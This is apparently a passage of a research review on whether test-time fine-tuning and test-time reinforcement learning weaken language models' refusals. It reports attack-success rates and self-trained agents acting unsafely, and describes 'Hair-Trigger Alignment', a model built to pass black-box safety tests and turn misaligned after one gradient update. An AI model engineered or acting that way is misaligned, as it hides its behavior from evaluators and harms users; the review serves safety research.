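A LoRA update for a single grid puzzle will probably leave refusals close to where they were. The full fine-tuning on synthetic puzzles that comes before it seems more likely to weaken them, since full fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples did severe damage in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Neither guess deserves much confidence, because the results for GSM8K differ so widely.

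The measurement would take little compute. Akyürek and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train on and answer 100 puzzles. Researchers could repeat that run and send 50 harmful requests to each updated model before resetting it. They would also need to send the same requests to the released model and the puzzle-trained one to tell which stage did any damage. Running the test on BIG-Bench Hard as well, with both separate and shared LoRA additions, would come closer to how people use chat models.

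## Updates on the model's own answers

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model trains on its own answers, and a majority vote among them determines which ones to reward. The questions are the only outside text in the update, so TTRL might weaken refusals less than training on text that someone else wrote. But the vote can also strengthen the model's existing habits.

### A vote among eight answers

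Suppose a model answers a maths question eight times. Three replies end in 12, two in 15, and one each in 9, 20 and 31. A program extracts these final answers $a_1, \dots, a_8$ and takes the most common one, 12, as the label $\hat{a}$. Three votes are enough, because the label only has to be more common than any other answer. The reward for reply $i$ is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat{a} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

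Zuo and colleagues pass these rewards to an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each reply with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

Here the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each reply that ends in 12 gets a value of +1.29 and each of the others gets −0.77. The gradient step makes replies with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable. If all eight replies had agreed, every reward would equal the mean and the question would produce no update.

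The program never checks whether 12 is correct. If the right answer is 15, the update pushes the model away from it. If the right answer is 40, which no reply gave, the label is wrong, but five of the eight rewards are still right because they give 0 to wrong replies. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, their labels were right 37% of the time but their rewards were right 92% of the time, because the model's wrong answers were scattered.

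Majority-vote rewards become unreliable when many of the model's wrong answers are the same. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority can reflect a systematic error, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer earns the reward and then gains votes in each round.

A large vote also turns a mild preference into a nearly certain label. Suppose the replies to a prompt can end in only two ways, and the model chooses the first 60% of the time. In a vote among 64 replies, the number that Zuo and colleagues use, the first ending wins about 93% of the time. The update makes that ending more likely, so it wins the next vote even more often. If the prompt is a harmful request, the same process should strengthen whichever response the model usually gives, whether refusal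 or compliance. A vote on a maths problem doesn't involve refusals, so any change in them would be a side effect of changing the shared weights.

### Training on maths alone

In a study published in March 2026, Khattar and colleagues looked for this side effect in 250-step runs on competition maths. They used eight problems per step and 64 votes per problem, and trained rank-64 LoRA additions at the same peak learning rate as Zuo and colleagues. The table shows ASR, in percent, on JailbreakV-28k, one of their three sets of harmful requests, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard 3. It includes the experiment in which they mixed 50 ordinary instructions into the maths problems.

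| Model | ASR, start | ASR, maths only | ASR, maths and instructions | Maths score, start | Maths score, maths only | Maths score, maths and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27 | 24 | 38 | 8.0 | 14.8 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22 | 21 | 25 | 24.0 | 37.7 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 | 7 | 22 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 4 | 20 | 22.0 | 31.5 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 9.5 |

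ASR was 0 to 3 points lower after training on maths alone. The updates also made every model better at maths, so this result is more relevant to an operator than the clean-prompt tests of Antonelli and colleagues.

Khattar and colleagues don't report error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds, so it is hard to know how much a score would vary by chance. One result suggests that it could vary a lot. On WildJailbreak, a different set of requests, Llama 3.2 3B's ASR fell from 35% to 5% after training on maths alone, but only to 16% when the training data also included harmful requests from WildJailbreak, which should have made the drop larger. The study also didn't test plainly worded harmful requests, which people are more likely to send by accident or out of curiosity.

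### Adding ordinary instructions

The 50 instructions came from UltraFeedback, a collection of everyday requests, and made up more than a third of the training prompts. With them in the mix, ASR on JailbreakV-28k rose in all five models, by 11, 3, 13, 16 and 2 points in the order of the table. (Llama 3.2 3B started this experiment at 4%, not 5%.)

Two of these increases are too small to mean much. Qwen2.5 1.5B's ASR moved between 21% and 25% during training on maths alone, so its final score of 25% here is within that range. Llama 3 8B's ASR reached 2% during its maths-only run, one point below its final score here. The other three increases are much larger than these fluctuations, and all three are in models with three billion parameters or fewer.

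Khattar and colleagues think that rewarding the model for following instructions makes it more willing to follow them in general, so it complies with more harmful requests. This fits what Qi and colleagues found after ordinary fine-tuning, but it doesn't fit well with how the reward is computed. Open-ended requests have no final answer for the program to extract, so it uses the last token of the reply instead, according to Khattar and colleagues. A bad poem therefore earns a reward if it ends with the same token as most of the other replies.

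GRPO makes the explanation harder still, because the values $A_i$ within a group sum to zero. If every reply in the group is helpful, the upward and downward pushes on helpfulness largely cancel, and the update mostly affects the features that distinguish the replies. Compliance should grow mainly when some replies are refusals and lose the vote. Khattar and colleagues don't report how often the models refused the UltraFeedback prompts.

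The runs with added instructions also lasted 350 steps instead of 250, so that the models would still get about as much maths training. There was no maths-only run of 350 steps for comparison, so the extra steps may have contributed to the rise in ASR. But they probably don't explain increases of 11 to 16 points, since ASR showed no clear upward trend during the 250 steps of maths-only training.

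The updates may also have done more general damage. Llama 3.2 1B ended with the same maths score it started with, and Llama 3.2 3B ended five points lower. An operator who checked accuracy would have had no reason to keep either update. Qwen2.5 0.5B is more worrying because it kept nearly all of its maths improvement while its ASR rose from 27% to 38%.

### When the model already refuses

Adding harmful requests to the training data often lowered ASR instead. Khattar and colleagues mixed requests from JailbreakV-28k into the maths problems and tested the models on other requests from the same collection. ASR fell from 27% to 5% in Qwen2.5 0.5B, from 22% to 10% in Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 9% to 2% in Llama 3.2 1B and from 5% to 1% in Llama 3.2 3B. It stayed at 1% in Llama 3 8B. The falls match the voting argument's prediction.

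The way the program reads the label probably contributed. Refusals tend to have more similar endings than harmful replies do. Suppose three of eight replies to a harmful request are refusals with the same last token, and the other five comply but each end differently. The refusals win the vote, with three votes for their ending and one for each of the others, even though most of the replies were harmful.

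This would explain why Qwen2.5 0.5B's ASR fell from 74% to 0% on a third collection of requests. Simple amplification can't explain the drop, because the model already complied with most of the requests and the vote might have been expected to make it comply even more. On the same collection, Qwen2.5 1.5B's ASR rose from 82% to 94%, as amplification predicts. A different way of extracting the label could change these results, so they are not a general property of majority voting.

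Some of the apparent safety gains may also come from damage to the models. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, scored 1.2% on maths when its training data included WildJailbreak requests, compared with 10.8% after training on maths alone. It often called a problem a classic and gave the answer as 0.

### Is self-made text gentler?

Training data is on-policy if the current version of the model wrote it. TTRL uses on-policy data because the model writes new answers as training goes on.

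In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether a model forgets less when it is trained on its own answers (on-policy training). They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, either by having it imitate written answers or by rewarding it for success through reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare the two methods at the same level of skill on the new task. On tests of earlier abilities, such as general knowledge and coding, the models trained with reinforcement learning scored almost as well as before, while the models that imitated written answers scored worse as they improved at the new task.

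Their explanation is that a model can usually solve a task in several ways, and reinforcement learning favours the solution closest to what the model already does. Suppose a model gives three replies to a question with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two are correct. The nearest distribution $q$ that is always correct drops the third reply and keeps the ratio between the other two, giving them probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. Its KL divergence from the original distribution $p$ is

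$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = -\ln(0.5 + 0.3) \approx 0.22.$$

If a dataset contains only the second reply, imitation pushes that reply's probability towards 1. The model is again always correct, but the divergence is now $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 ends at the solution nearest the original model, even without a penalty for moving away from it.

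In the language-model experiments, the KL divergence on the new task, here measured from the original model to the updated one, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image classifier, it explained 96%. When the classifier was trained with ordinary supervised learning on labels constructed to keep the divergence as low as possible, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This suggests that what the model learns to produce matters more than the training algorithm.

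#### Old answers and fresh answers

It isn't enough for the model to have written the text at some point. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared training a model to imitate a larger model's answers, training it to imitate correct answers it had written before training began, and training it with reinforcement learning. The table shows the average number of points each model lost on tasks it wasn't trained on. A negative number means it improved.

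| Model and training task | Own answers, written once | Larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, following instructions | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, arithmetic | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, following instructions | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
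| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, arithmetic | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

In three of the six comparisons, training on the model's own answers caused more forgetting than training on the larger model's. Most of the forgetting disappeared when the model wrote a new set of answers before each pass through the data. A test-time method that has the model write its attempts once, then trains on them for many steps with the next-token loss, may therefore behave more like ordinary fine-tuning than like TTRL.

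The experiments of Luo, Li and Ghanem seem to show the reverse. In their long text streams, training on freshly written text did the damage, while training on text from a frozen model did very little. The difference may be that their models trained on everything they wrote, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues checked whether answers were correct. TTRL is in between because it selects among answers, but by the model's own votes. That could go wrong if the votes are unreliable, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that other researchers have documented TTRL runs that failed or collapsed.

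#### Does less forgetting mean more refusals?

Shenfeld and colleagues did not test refusals. Chen and colleagues measured forgetting on five tasks, including two safety datasets, but they report only the average. A ten-point loss on one safety dataset would add two points to the average loss, which was under one point in 10 of their 12 reinforcement-learning runs. A large loss of safety is therefore unlikely in most of these runs, though gains on other tasks could have hidden one.

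They also disagree with Shenfeld and colleagues about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Across their own experiments on the two smaller models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

In Chen and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, an explicit penalty on KL divergence made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Khattar and colleagues used no such penalty, and two of their three largest increases in attack success rate came from Llama models trained partly on instructions. Those runs would be worth repeating with a penalty, although Chen and colleagues rewarded correct answers and the TTRL runs rewarded matching last tokens.

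### Refusals after longer self-training

One study measured safety directly after models had trained themselves for longer, and its results are less reassuring. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three chat models with EVOL-RL, a method for improving mathematical reasoning without labels. Like TTRL, it selects answers by majority vote, but it also encourages variety among them. After 500 steps, the refusal rate on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench had fallen from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen3-4B, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma 2 2B and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama 3.2 1B. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

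Llama 3.2 1B is also one of the models that Khattar and colleagues trained on maths, and they saw its ASR go from 9% to 7%. Several differences could account for the conflict:

- Liu and colleagues counted refusals, while Khattar and colleagues counted harmful replies. Liu and colleagues assume that a model which refuses 70% of harmful requests complies with the rest, which may overstate the harm because some replies are neither refusals nor harmful.
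- They trained for twice as many steps, with 32 prompts per step instead of eight. That makes eight times as many prompts in total.
- AdvBench requests are plainly worded, and the models refused nearly all of them at first. The JailbreakV-28k requests already got past some of the refusals, so the two tests may pick up different kinds of damage.

The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain. Liu and colleagues report a refusal rate of 96.22% for Llama 3.2 1B before training, but no whole number of refusals out of 520 gives that figure, so it may be an average over several tests. Still, a fall of more than 20 points in the refusal rate of all three models is hard to dismiss.

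#### Models that invent their own tasks

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied self-evolving agents, AI systems that keep changing through their own experience. Some update their weights. In Absolute Zero, for example, a model invents coding tasks, tries to solve them and learns from the results of running the code. Shao and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training on three collections of harmful requests. The share of safe replies fell in all 12 comparisons, by between 2.7 and 11.6 percentage points. They also ran the training themselves on two of the models for 200 steps, tested them every ten steps and found that safety declined gradually.

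Refusals of requests for malicious code fell much further, from 31.3% to 0.6% in a seven-billion-parameter coding model and from 32.5% to 5.0% in a 14-billion-parameter one. The training consisted of coding tasks, so refusals may be most at risk when the harmful request resembles the training tasks. If so, maths would be an unusually safe subject for TTRL, and the reassuring maths-only result might not apply to updates on programming questions.

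But these were base and coding models, not chat models with full safety training. Between 18% and 45% of their replies were already unsafe before they trained on their own tasks. The experiment is therefore evidence that self-training can make a model less cautious, but weaker evidence that it undoes a chat model's refusals.

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, a system that learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks of increasing difficulty. After this self-training, its rate of unsafe actions on a safety benchmark rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on tasks involving phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs. When a user asked for help putting a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers, the self-trained agent opened an image editor and started work. Shao and colleagues report that it had explicitly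 refused harmful instructions before the self-training.

Self-evolving agents can become less safe without weight updates, so not all of their failures are evidence about such updates. Shao and colleagues also gave a 480-billion-parameter coding model written strategies from its earlier work, without changing its weights. It then refused 54.4% of malicious coding requests, down from 99.4%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that harmless stored experience can lead an agent to take unsafe actions. Resetting the weights after each answer would not help in these cases, because the experience is in the prompt.

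The experiments that change the weights, including those of Cho and colleagues, make it unlikely that training a model on data it generated fully preserves its refusals. Khattar and colleagues' results suggest that a shorter training run on maths, with LoRA and a low learning rate, can avoid most of the damage. Nobody has yet varied these settings one at a time to find out which ones matter.

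## How the number of steps and the learning rate change the damage

Anyone who runs test-time training must choose the number of steps and the learning rate. If poor settings caused most of the lost refusals, an operator could avoid the problem just by choosing better ones.

### Settings in ordinary fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues varied the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples in each step) when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca. The official settings were a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and batches of 128. Raising the learning rate to $5\times10^{-5}$ and shrinking the batches to 64, 32 or 16 generally led to more harmful replies, possibly because the updates were larger and less stable. But one pass through Alpaca takes about 400 steps with batches of 128 and about 3,100 with batches of 16, so the harm from smaller batches could come from noisier steps, from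 the greater number of steps, or from both.

More passes through the data did not necessarily lead to more harmful replies. Qi and colleagues think this is because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

Guan and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2 with outlier examples from Dolly. At learning rates above $5\times10^{-5}$, harmfulness rose consistently and then levelled off, and they suggest using a lower rate as a simple protection. However, $5\times10^{-5}$ is not a general safety limit, because they had picked these examples for the damage they do. They also tried batches of 2 to 40 examples, and harmfulness peaked at batches of 10 to 20. With 100 examples and their usual five passes, a batch size of 2 means 250 steps and a batch size of 20 means 25, so the runs with the most steps were not the most harmful.

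Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings are the main cause of lost safety. Among the experiments described earlier, the best support comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues, who prevented most of the damage by starting their runs more gently. The model learned its tasks just as well, which is important because a lower learning rate can look safer simply because the model learns less.

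Settings can't explain all of the damage, though, because Llama 2 lost some of its refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments even at the official settings. The choice of data also matters. When Guan and colleagues trained the same model on all of Alpaca, its average harmfulness score was only 1.38, compared with 3.47 for their 100 outliers. A high learning rate seems to do the most damage when the data already push the model toward harmful behavior.

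### The fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues model mathematically how damage grows during training. They measure damage as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal replies, such as refusals of harmful requests. For a small change in the weights $\Delta\theta$, the damage is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$, the same expression as before, with the Fisher matrix $F$ averaged over the prompts that call for those replies. Let $P$ be the projection onto the few sharpest directions, and define the drift as $d = \|F^{1/2}P\,\Delta\theta\|$. The damage is then at least about $\tfrac{1}{2}d^2$, so doubling the drift quadruples this lower bound.

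The remaining question is how fast the drift grows. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss at the start, and let $t$ be training time, which is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If the weights follow the gradient smoothly, their movement is

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3).$$

The first term is movement in a straight line. The second describes how the path bends, because the gradient itself changes as the weights move. If $g$ almost completely avoids the sharp directions, the first term adds hardly any drift, and the drift comes mainly from the bend. With $\gamma = \|F^{1/2}P\,(\nabla g)\,g\|$ as the strength of the bend towards the sharp directions, the drift is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2$. Putting the two results together gives

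$$\text{damage} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\gamma^2 t^4.$$

When the damage grows in proportion to $t^4$, doubling the training time multiplies it by 16, and training ten times as long multiplies it by 10,000. If the first gradient already points partly along the sharp directions, the damage starts sooner but grows more slowly. The drift then grows in proportion to $t$ and the damage in proportion to $t^2$, so doubling the time only quadruples the damage.

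The law depends on several assumptions:

- Nearly all of the sensitivity lies in a few sharp directions.
- The first gradient almost completely avoids those directions.
- The path bends towards them, so $\gamma$ is not zero.
- The model starts out ideal, with exactly the reply probabilities its developer wanted. Springer and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough.
- The weights follow plain gradient descent in infinitely small steps, for a short time.

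The proof also has a gap. The error in the formula for damage can be as large as a constant times $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The guaranteed minimum can therefore fall below zero in the early period the law is meant to describe. A tighter estimate of the error might close the gap.

The paper's experiments compare finished models, so they don't test the growth rate. Testing the law would require measuring the same model repeatedly during training.

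They also describe the loss of safety under these conditions as structurally inevitable and say that all fine-tuning made their models more harmful, but their results include two exceptions. Llama-3.2-3B had an average harmfulness score of 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either chat summaries or 100 maths problems. Full fine-tuning on the same maths problems raised its score to 1.38 and raised Qwen3-1.7B's from 1.24 to 3.42. They trained Qwen3-1.7B at twice the learning rate, which may have contributed to the gap, but they used only one rate per model, so differences between the models could also explain it.

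Other studies differ on the shape of the curve. Wang, Zhang and colleagues saw safety fall slowly and then collapse, roughly like a fourth-power curve. Qi, Panda and colleagues saw most of the damage in the first ten steps and little afterwards, which looks like the opposite. The law covers only the start of training, so a curve that later flattens doesn't refute it. But an operator can't assume that the first few steps are safe.

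### Damage after a single step

A single step is a hard case for the law. Real training moves the weights in separate jumps, and under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, the movement after $S$ steps is about

$$\theta_S - \theta_0 \approx -S\alpha\,g + \frac{S(S-1)}{2}\,\alpha^2\,(\nabla g)\,g.$$

For $S = 1$ the second term is zero, because the path can't bend before the second gradient. If the first gradient avoids the sharp directions, one small step should therefore do almost no harm. Yet in the clean-prompt tests of Antonelli and colleagues, one LoRA step on a harmful request raised the ASR@10 of Qwen2.5 7B from 2% to 38%, and one step of full fine-tuning raised it to 36%.

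The training text may be part of the reason. A gradient computed on the words of a harmful request could easily point along directions that affect refusals. This experiment would then fall in the faster-starting case, where damage grows with $t^2$. Training on a grid puzzle might have a different effect.

The optimizer may also matter. Antonelli and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam, the most common method for training language models. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. On the first step, the estimate equals the gradient's actual size, so every weight whose gradient isn't negligible moves by almost exactly the learning rate, whether that gradient is large or small.

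Adam can remove the protection that the law assumes. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient is $(1,\ 0.01)$, and refusals are sensitive only to movement along $(0.01,\ -1)$. These two directions are at right angles, so a plain gradient step does not affect refusals. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, along $(1,\ 1)$. The second weight now moves as far as the first, and its movement is almost entirely in the sensitive direction. The effect would be less extreme in a real model, but an Adam step can still move along sharp directions that the gradient avoids.

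Finally, the step may have been too large for formulas that describe small changes to apply. Any of these explanations would account for the result, but none implies that one step is safe by default.

### Were the longer runs safer?

In the clean-prompt tests, the average damage fell as the number of steps rose. The table shows ASR@10 in percent, averaged over seven models for LoRA and five for full fine-tuning.

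| Training and test requests | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, AdvBench | 4.0 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| LoRA, JailbreakBench | 4.7 | 19.6 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 8.6 |
| LoRA, Transluce | 30.4 | 46.4 | 42.0 | 29.5 | 26.2 |
| Full fine-tuning, AdvBench | 4.4 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

Antonelli and colleagues generally used lower learning rates for longer runs, so their results don't show that more steps are safer. The average LoRA learning rate was $1.1\times10^{-4}$ for one step and $3.1\times10^{-5}$ for ten.

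The runs with full fine-tuning are easier to interpret because they have fewer settings. The next table gives ASR@10 on AdvBench in percent, with the learning rate in brackets, in units of $10^{-5}$.

| Model | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 18 (5) | 10 (2) | 8 (2) | 4 (1) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 36 (5) | 16 (2) | 6 (1) | 6 (1) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 6 (5) | 4 (3) | 2 (2) | 2 (2) |
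| Llama3 8B | 2 | 0 (0.75) | 24 (2) | 20 (1) | 22 (1) |
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 18 (1) | 6 (0.5) | 8 (0.5) | 6 (0.3) |

For each model, ASR@10 never fell as the learning rate rose. In four of the models, the one-step run also had the highest learning rate, so we can't separate the effects of the two from the table. The Llama3 8B results help because its one-step run had the lowest learning rate. That run produced no harmful replies, and the damage appeared in the two-step run, which had the highest rate. The pattern was much the same for the other two sets of requests. The highest learning rate gave the highest or joint-highest ASR@10 in nine of the ten combinations of model and request set, and was one percentage point short of it in the tenth.

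The table also contains five pairs of runs with the same model and learning rate in which one run had two or two and a half times as many steps as the other, such as Llama3 8B at five and ten steps. Across the three sets of requests, ASR@10 was higher in the longer run in six comparisons, lower in seven and unchanged in two. Under the fourth-power law, doubling the steps at a fixed learning rate would multiply early damage by 16, but the table shows no such increase. This isn't a strict test, because the law concerns log-probabilities and these runs may already have been past the early period.

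Two pairs of LoRA runs also differed only in the number of steps. ASR@10 on AdvBench rose from 4% to 14% in Qwen2.5 7B with ten steps instead of five, and from 6% to 8% in Gemma 7B with two instead of one. More steps may therefore do some extra damage, but the learning rate seems to matter more.

The ten-step updates could still change the models substantially despite their lower learning rates. With the same settings but deliberately harmful training data, the average ASR@10 under LoRA rose from 42.9% after one step to 90.0% after ten. Ten steps on harmful data were thus enough to remove most refusals, but ten steps on the clean prompt mostly did not have this effect.

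These comparisons use runs that Antonelli and colleagues designed for another purpose. They chose the learning rates for an adversarial condition. Longer training may also break more replies, and broken replies count as safe. A proper experiment would test every combination of learning rate and step count and measure how much each combination improves the model's answers.

### How far the weights can move

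Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough upper limit on how far Adam can move each weight in full fine-tuning. Guan and colleagues took 25 steps at $5\times10^{-5}$ in one of their 100-example runs. Assuming they used Adam, the limit is

$$25 \times 5\times10^{-5} = 1.25\times10^{-3}.$$

Antonelli and colleagues took ten steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ with three of their models, which limits the movement of each weight to $10^{-4}$. The fine-tuning run could move each weight up to 12.5 times as far. This is a good reason not to apply results from 100-example fine-tuning directly to test-time updates, even when the step counts are similar.

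But a smaller limit doesn't always mean less damage. For Qwen2.5 7B, one step at $5\times10^{-5}$ and five steps at $10^{-5}$ have the same limit, but ASR@10 was 36% after the single step and 6% after the five steps.

With one step, most weights move nearly as far as the limit allows, because Adam's first step moves them by the full learning rate. Over five steps, a weight may go up three times and down twice, which leaves it only one step from where it started. The gradient is also recomputed between small steps, whereas a single large step can overshoot. An operator who wants a certain amount of adaptation may do better with several small steps than with one large one, though this comparison comes from only one pair of runs on one model.

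#### Why LoRA learning rates don't compare

The same calculation doesn't work for LoRA, because the learning rate applies to the two small added matrices and not to the model's original weights. In the version that Antonelli and colleagues used, the model computes with

$$W' = W + \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{r}}\,BA,$$

where $r$ is the rank and $\kappa$ is a scaling factor that the operator chooses. $B$ normally starts at zero and $A$ starts with small random numbers. After one step, the change in $W$ depends on the learning rate, $\kappa$ and the starting size of $A$. Doubling $\kappa$ roughly doubles the change without affecting the learning rate.

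In the clean-prompt tests on Qwen2.5 7B, the LoRA learning rate and $\kappa$ were both four times as high in the one-step run as in the ten-step run ($\kappa$ was 256 compared with 64). The single step therefore changed $W$ by roughly 16 times as much as the first step of the ten-step run.

The product of $\kappa$, the learning rate and the number of steps is a rough measure of the strength of a LoRA update. Antonelli and colleagues tested 28 combinations of model and step count on AdvBench. On average, ASR@10 rose by 11 percentage points in the half with the stronger updates by this measure and fell by about one point in the other half.

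The two halves contain mostly different models, which could explain some of the gap. But Llama3 8B appears in both, and its ASR@10 was 22% in both of its runs with stronger settings and 0% and 2% in its runs with weaker ones. Every run of Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B is in the weaker half, so the weaker settings may be part of the reason these two large models seemed to resist clean-prompt updates.

Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning by multiplying steps by learning rate can be misleading. In test-time reinforcement learning, the maths runs of Khattar and colleagues took 250 LoRA steps at a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, which gives a product of $1.25\times10^{-4}$. Ten steps of full fine-tuning at $10^{-5}$ happen to give a similar product, $10^{-4}$. The two updates could still differ greatly in strength, because the product limits how far the original weights move in full fine-tuning,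 but how far the entries in $A$ and $B$ move in LoRA.

On Tinker, Antonelli and colleagues used a LoRA learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, which adds up to $2\times10^{-3}$ over ten steps. That is more than the total for the 100-example run of full fine-tuning, yet clean-prompt training did no damage. If $\kappa$ differs between systems, a learning rate that does damage on one may do none on another.

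### Updates that accumulate

Small changes can add up if the operator keeps the updates from one query to the next. Ten steps of full fine-tuning at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ can move a weight by up to $10^{-4}$. After 13 queries with the updates kept, the maximum possible change to a weight is larger than in the 100-example run.

The damage from repeated updates depends on whether they push in the same direction. Suppose each update causes the same amount of drift along a sharp direction. If 100 updates all push the same way, they cause 100 times the drift of one update and 10,000 times the damage, because damage grows with the square of the drift. If each update pushes randomly one way or the other, the drift grows only about tenfold and the damage about a hundredfold. Updates from queries on one subject are more likely to push the same way, so a coding assistant that keeps its updates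 might be at greater risk than a general chatbot.

Adam could make this worse if the program restarts it for each query, because the first step after each restart moves most weights by the full learning rate. Keeping Adam's running averages between queries would often make the steps smaller when successive queries have gradients that point in different directions.

Long self-training runs come closest to a direct test, and their results are mixed. Harmful replies hardly rose in the maths runs of Khattar and colleagues, but refusal rates fell sharply in the longer runs of Liu and colleagues.

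Updates with a low learning rate may not remove damage from earlier updates. Guan and colleagues first trained Llama 2 on 100 outlier examples and then on 2,000 ordinary clinical questions. After the second stage, the average harmfulness score was 3.39 with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, 3.20 with $8\times10^{-6}$ and 2.78 with $2\times10^{-5}$. A model trained only on the clinical questions scored 1.31. The higher learning rates erased more of the earlier damage, probably because they made the model forget more of everything it had recently learned. A low learning rate tends to preserve the model's current behavior, which helps if its refusals are intact but not if an earlier update has weakened them.

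### A model built to fail after one step

In all of these experiments, the damage came from updating an ordinary model. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) shows experimentally that a model can also be deliberately made fragile through special training, so that it behaves well until it receives a single harmless gradient update and then becomes misaligned.

The paper also proves that black-box tests, which use only a model's replies, can't rule this out. The proof works because different weights can produce exactly the same replies. Inserting a matrix $A$ and its inverse between two layers leaves the output unchanged, because the two cancel, but it changes how the layers respond to training.

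Two models with identical outputs can change by very different amounts after the same training step. Suppose a tiny network's output is $w_2 w_1 x$. A model with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and one with $w_1 = 0.01$ and $w_2 = 100$ both multiply every input by 1, so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them. Suppose each is then trained for one step on $x = 1$, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a loss that falls by one unit for each unit that the output falls. In the first model, both weights drop to 0.99 and the output becomes about 0.98. In the second, the gradient for $w_1$ is 100, so $w_1$ drops from 0.01 to −0.99 and the output becomes about −99.

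A real fragile model could pass any fixed safety benchmark without matching a safe model on every possible input. Its maker could train it on the benchmark's questions, so that it passes them all and still fails after the update. A perfect safety score with frozen weights therefore doesn't prove that a model will stay safe after even one step of test-time training.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* leaves open whether such extreme fragility ever arises by accident. The jump in Qwen2.5 7B after one step isn't good evidence of accidental fragility, because that model's ASR@10 hardly rose when Antonelli and colleagues used five smaller steps.

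## Objectives and constraints that protect refusals during the update

A low learning rate shrinks the whole update, including the part that improves the answer. An operator might prefer to reduce only the part that weakens refusals, by changing the training loss, altering the gradients or limiting which weights can change. Researchers developed these protections for ordinary fine-tuning, which often lasts hundreds of steps. A test-time update may take only one step, and some of the protections do nothing in the first step.

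### Penalties for leaving the aligned model

The simplest safety-preserving regularizer (a term added to the training loss to protect safety behavior) penalises distance from the aligned weights $\theta_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; D) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. It costs almost nothing to compute, but it resists useful changes as much as harmful ones. A KL penalty compares the model's output probabilities instead:

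$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; D) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in S}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

To protect refusals, the set $S$ should contain harmful requests. Springer and colleagues point out that the loss of safety depends on divergence on prompts that call for safe replies, which may look nothing like the training prompts. A penalty computed on grid puzzles could stay small while refusals disappear. Including harmful requests adds a forward and a backward pass on them to each step, though the operator can compute the aligned model's probabilities once and store them.

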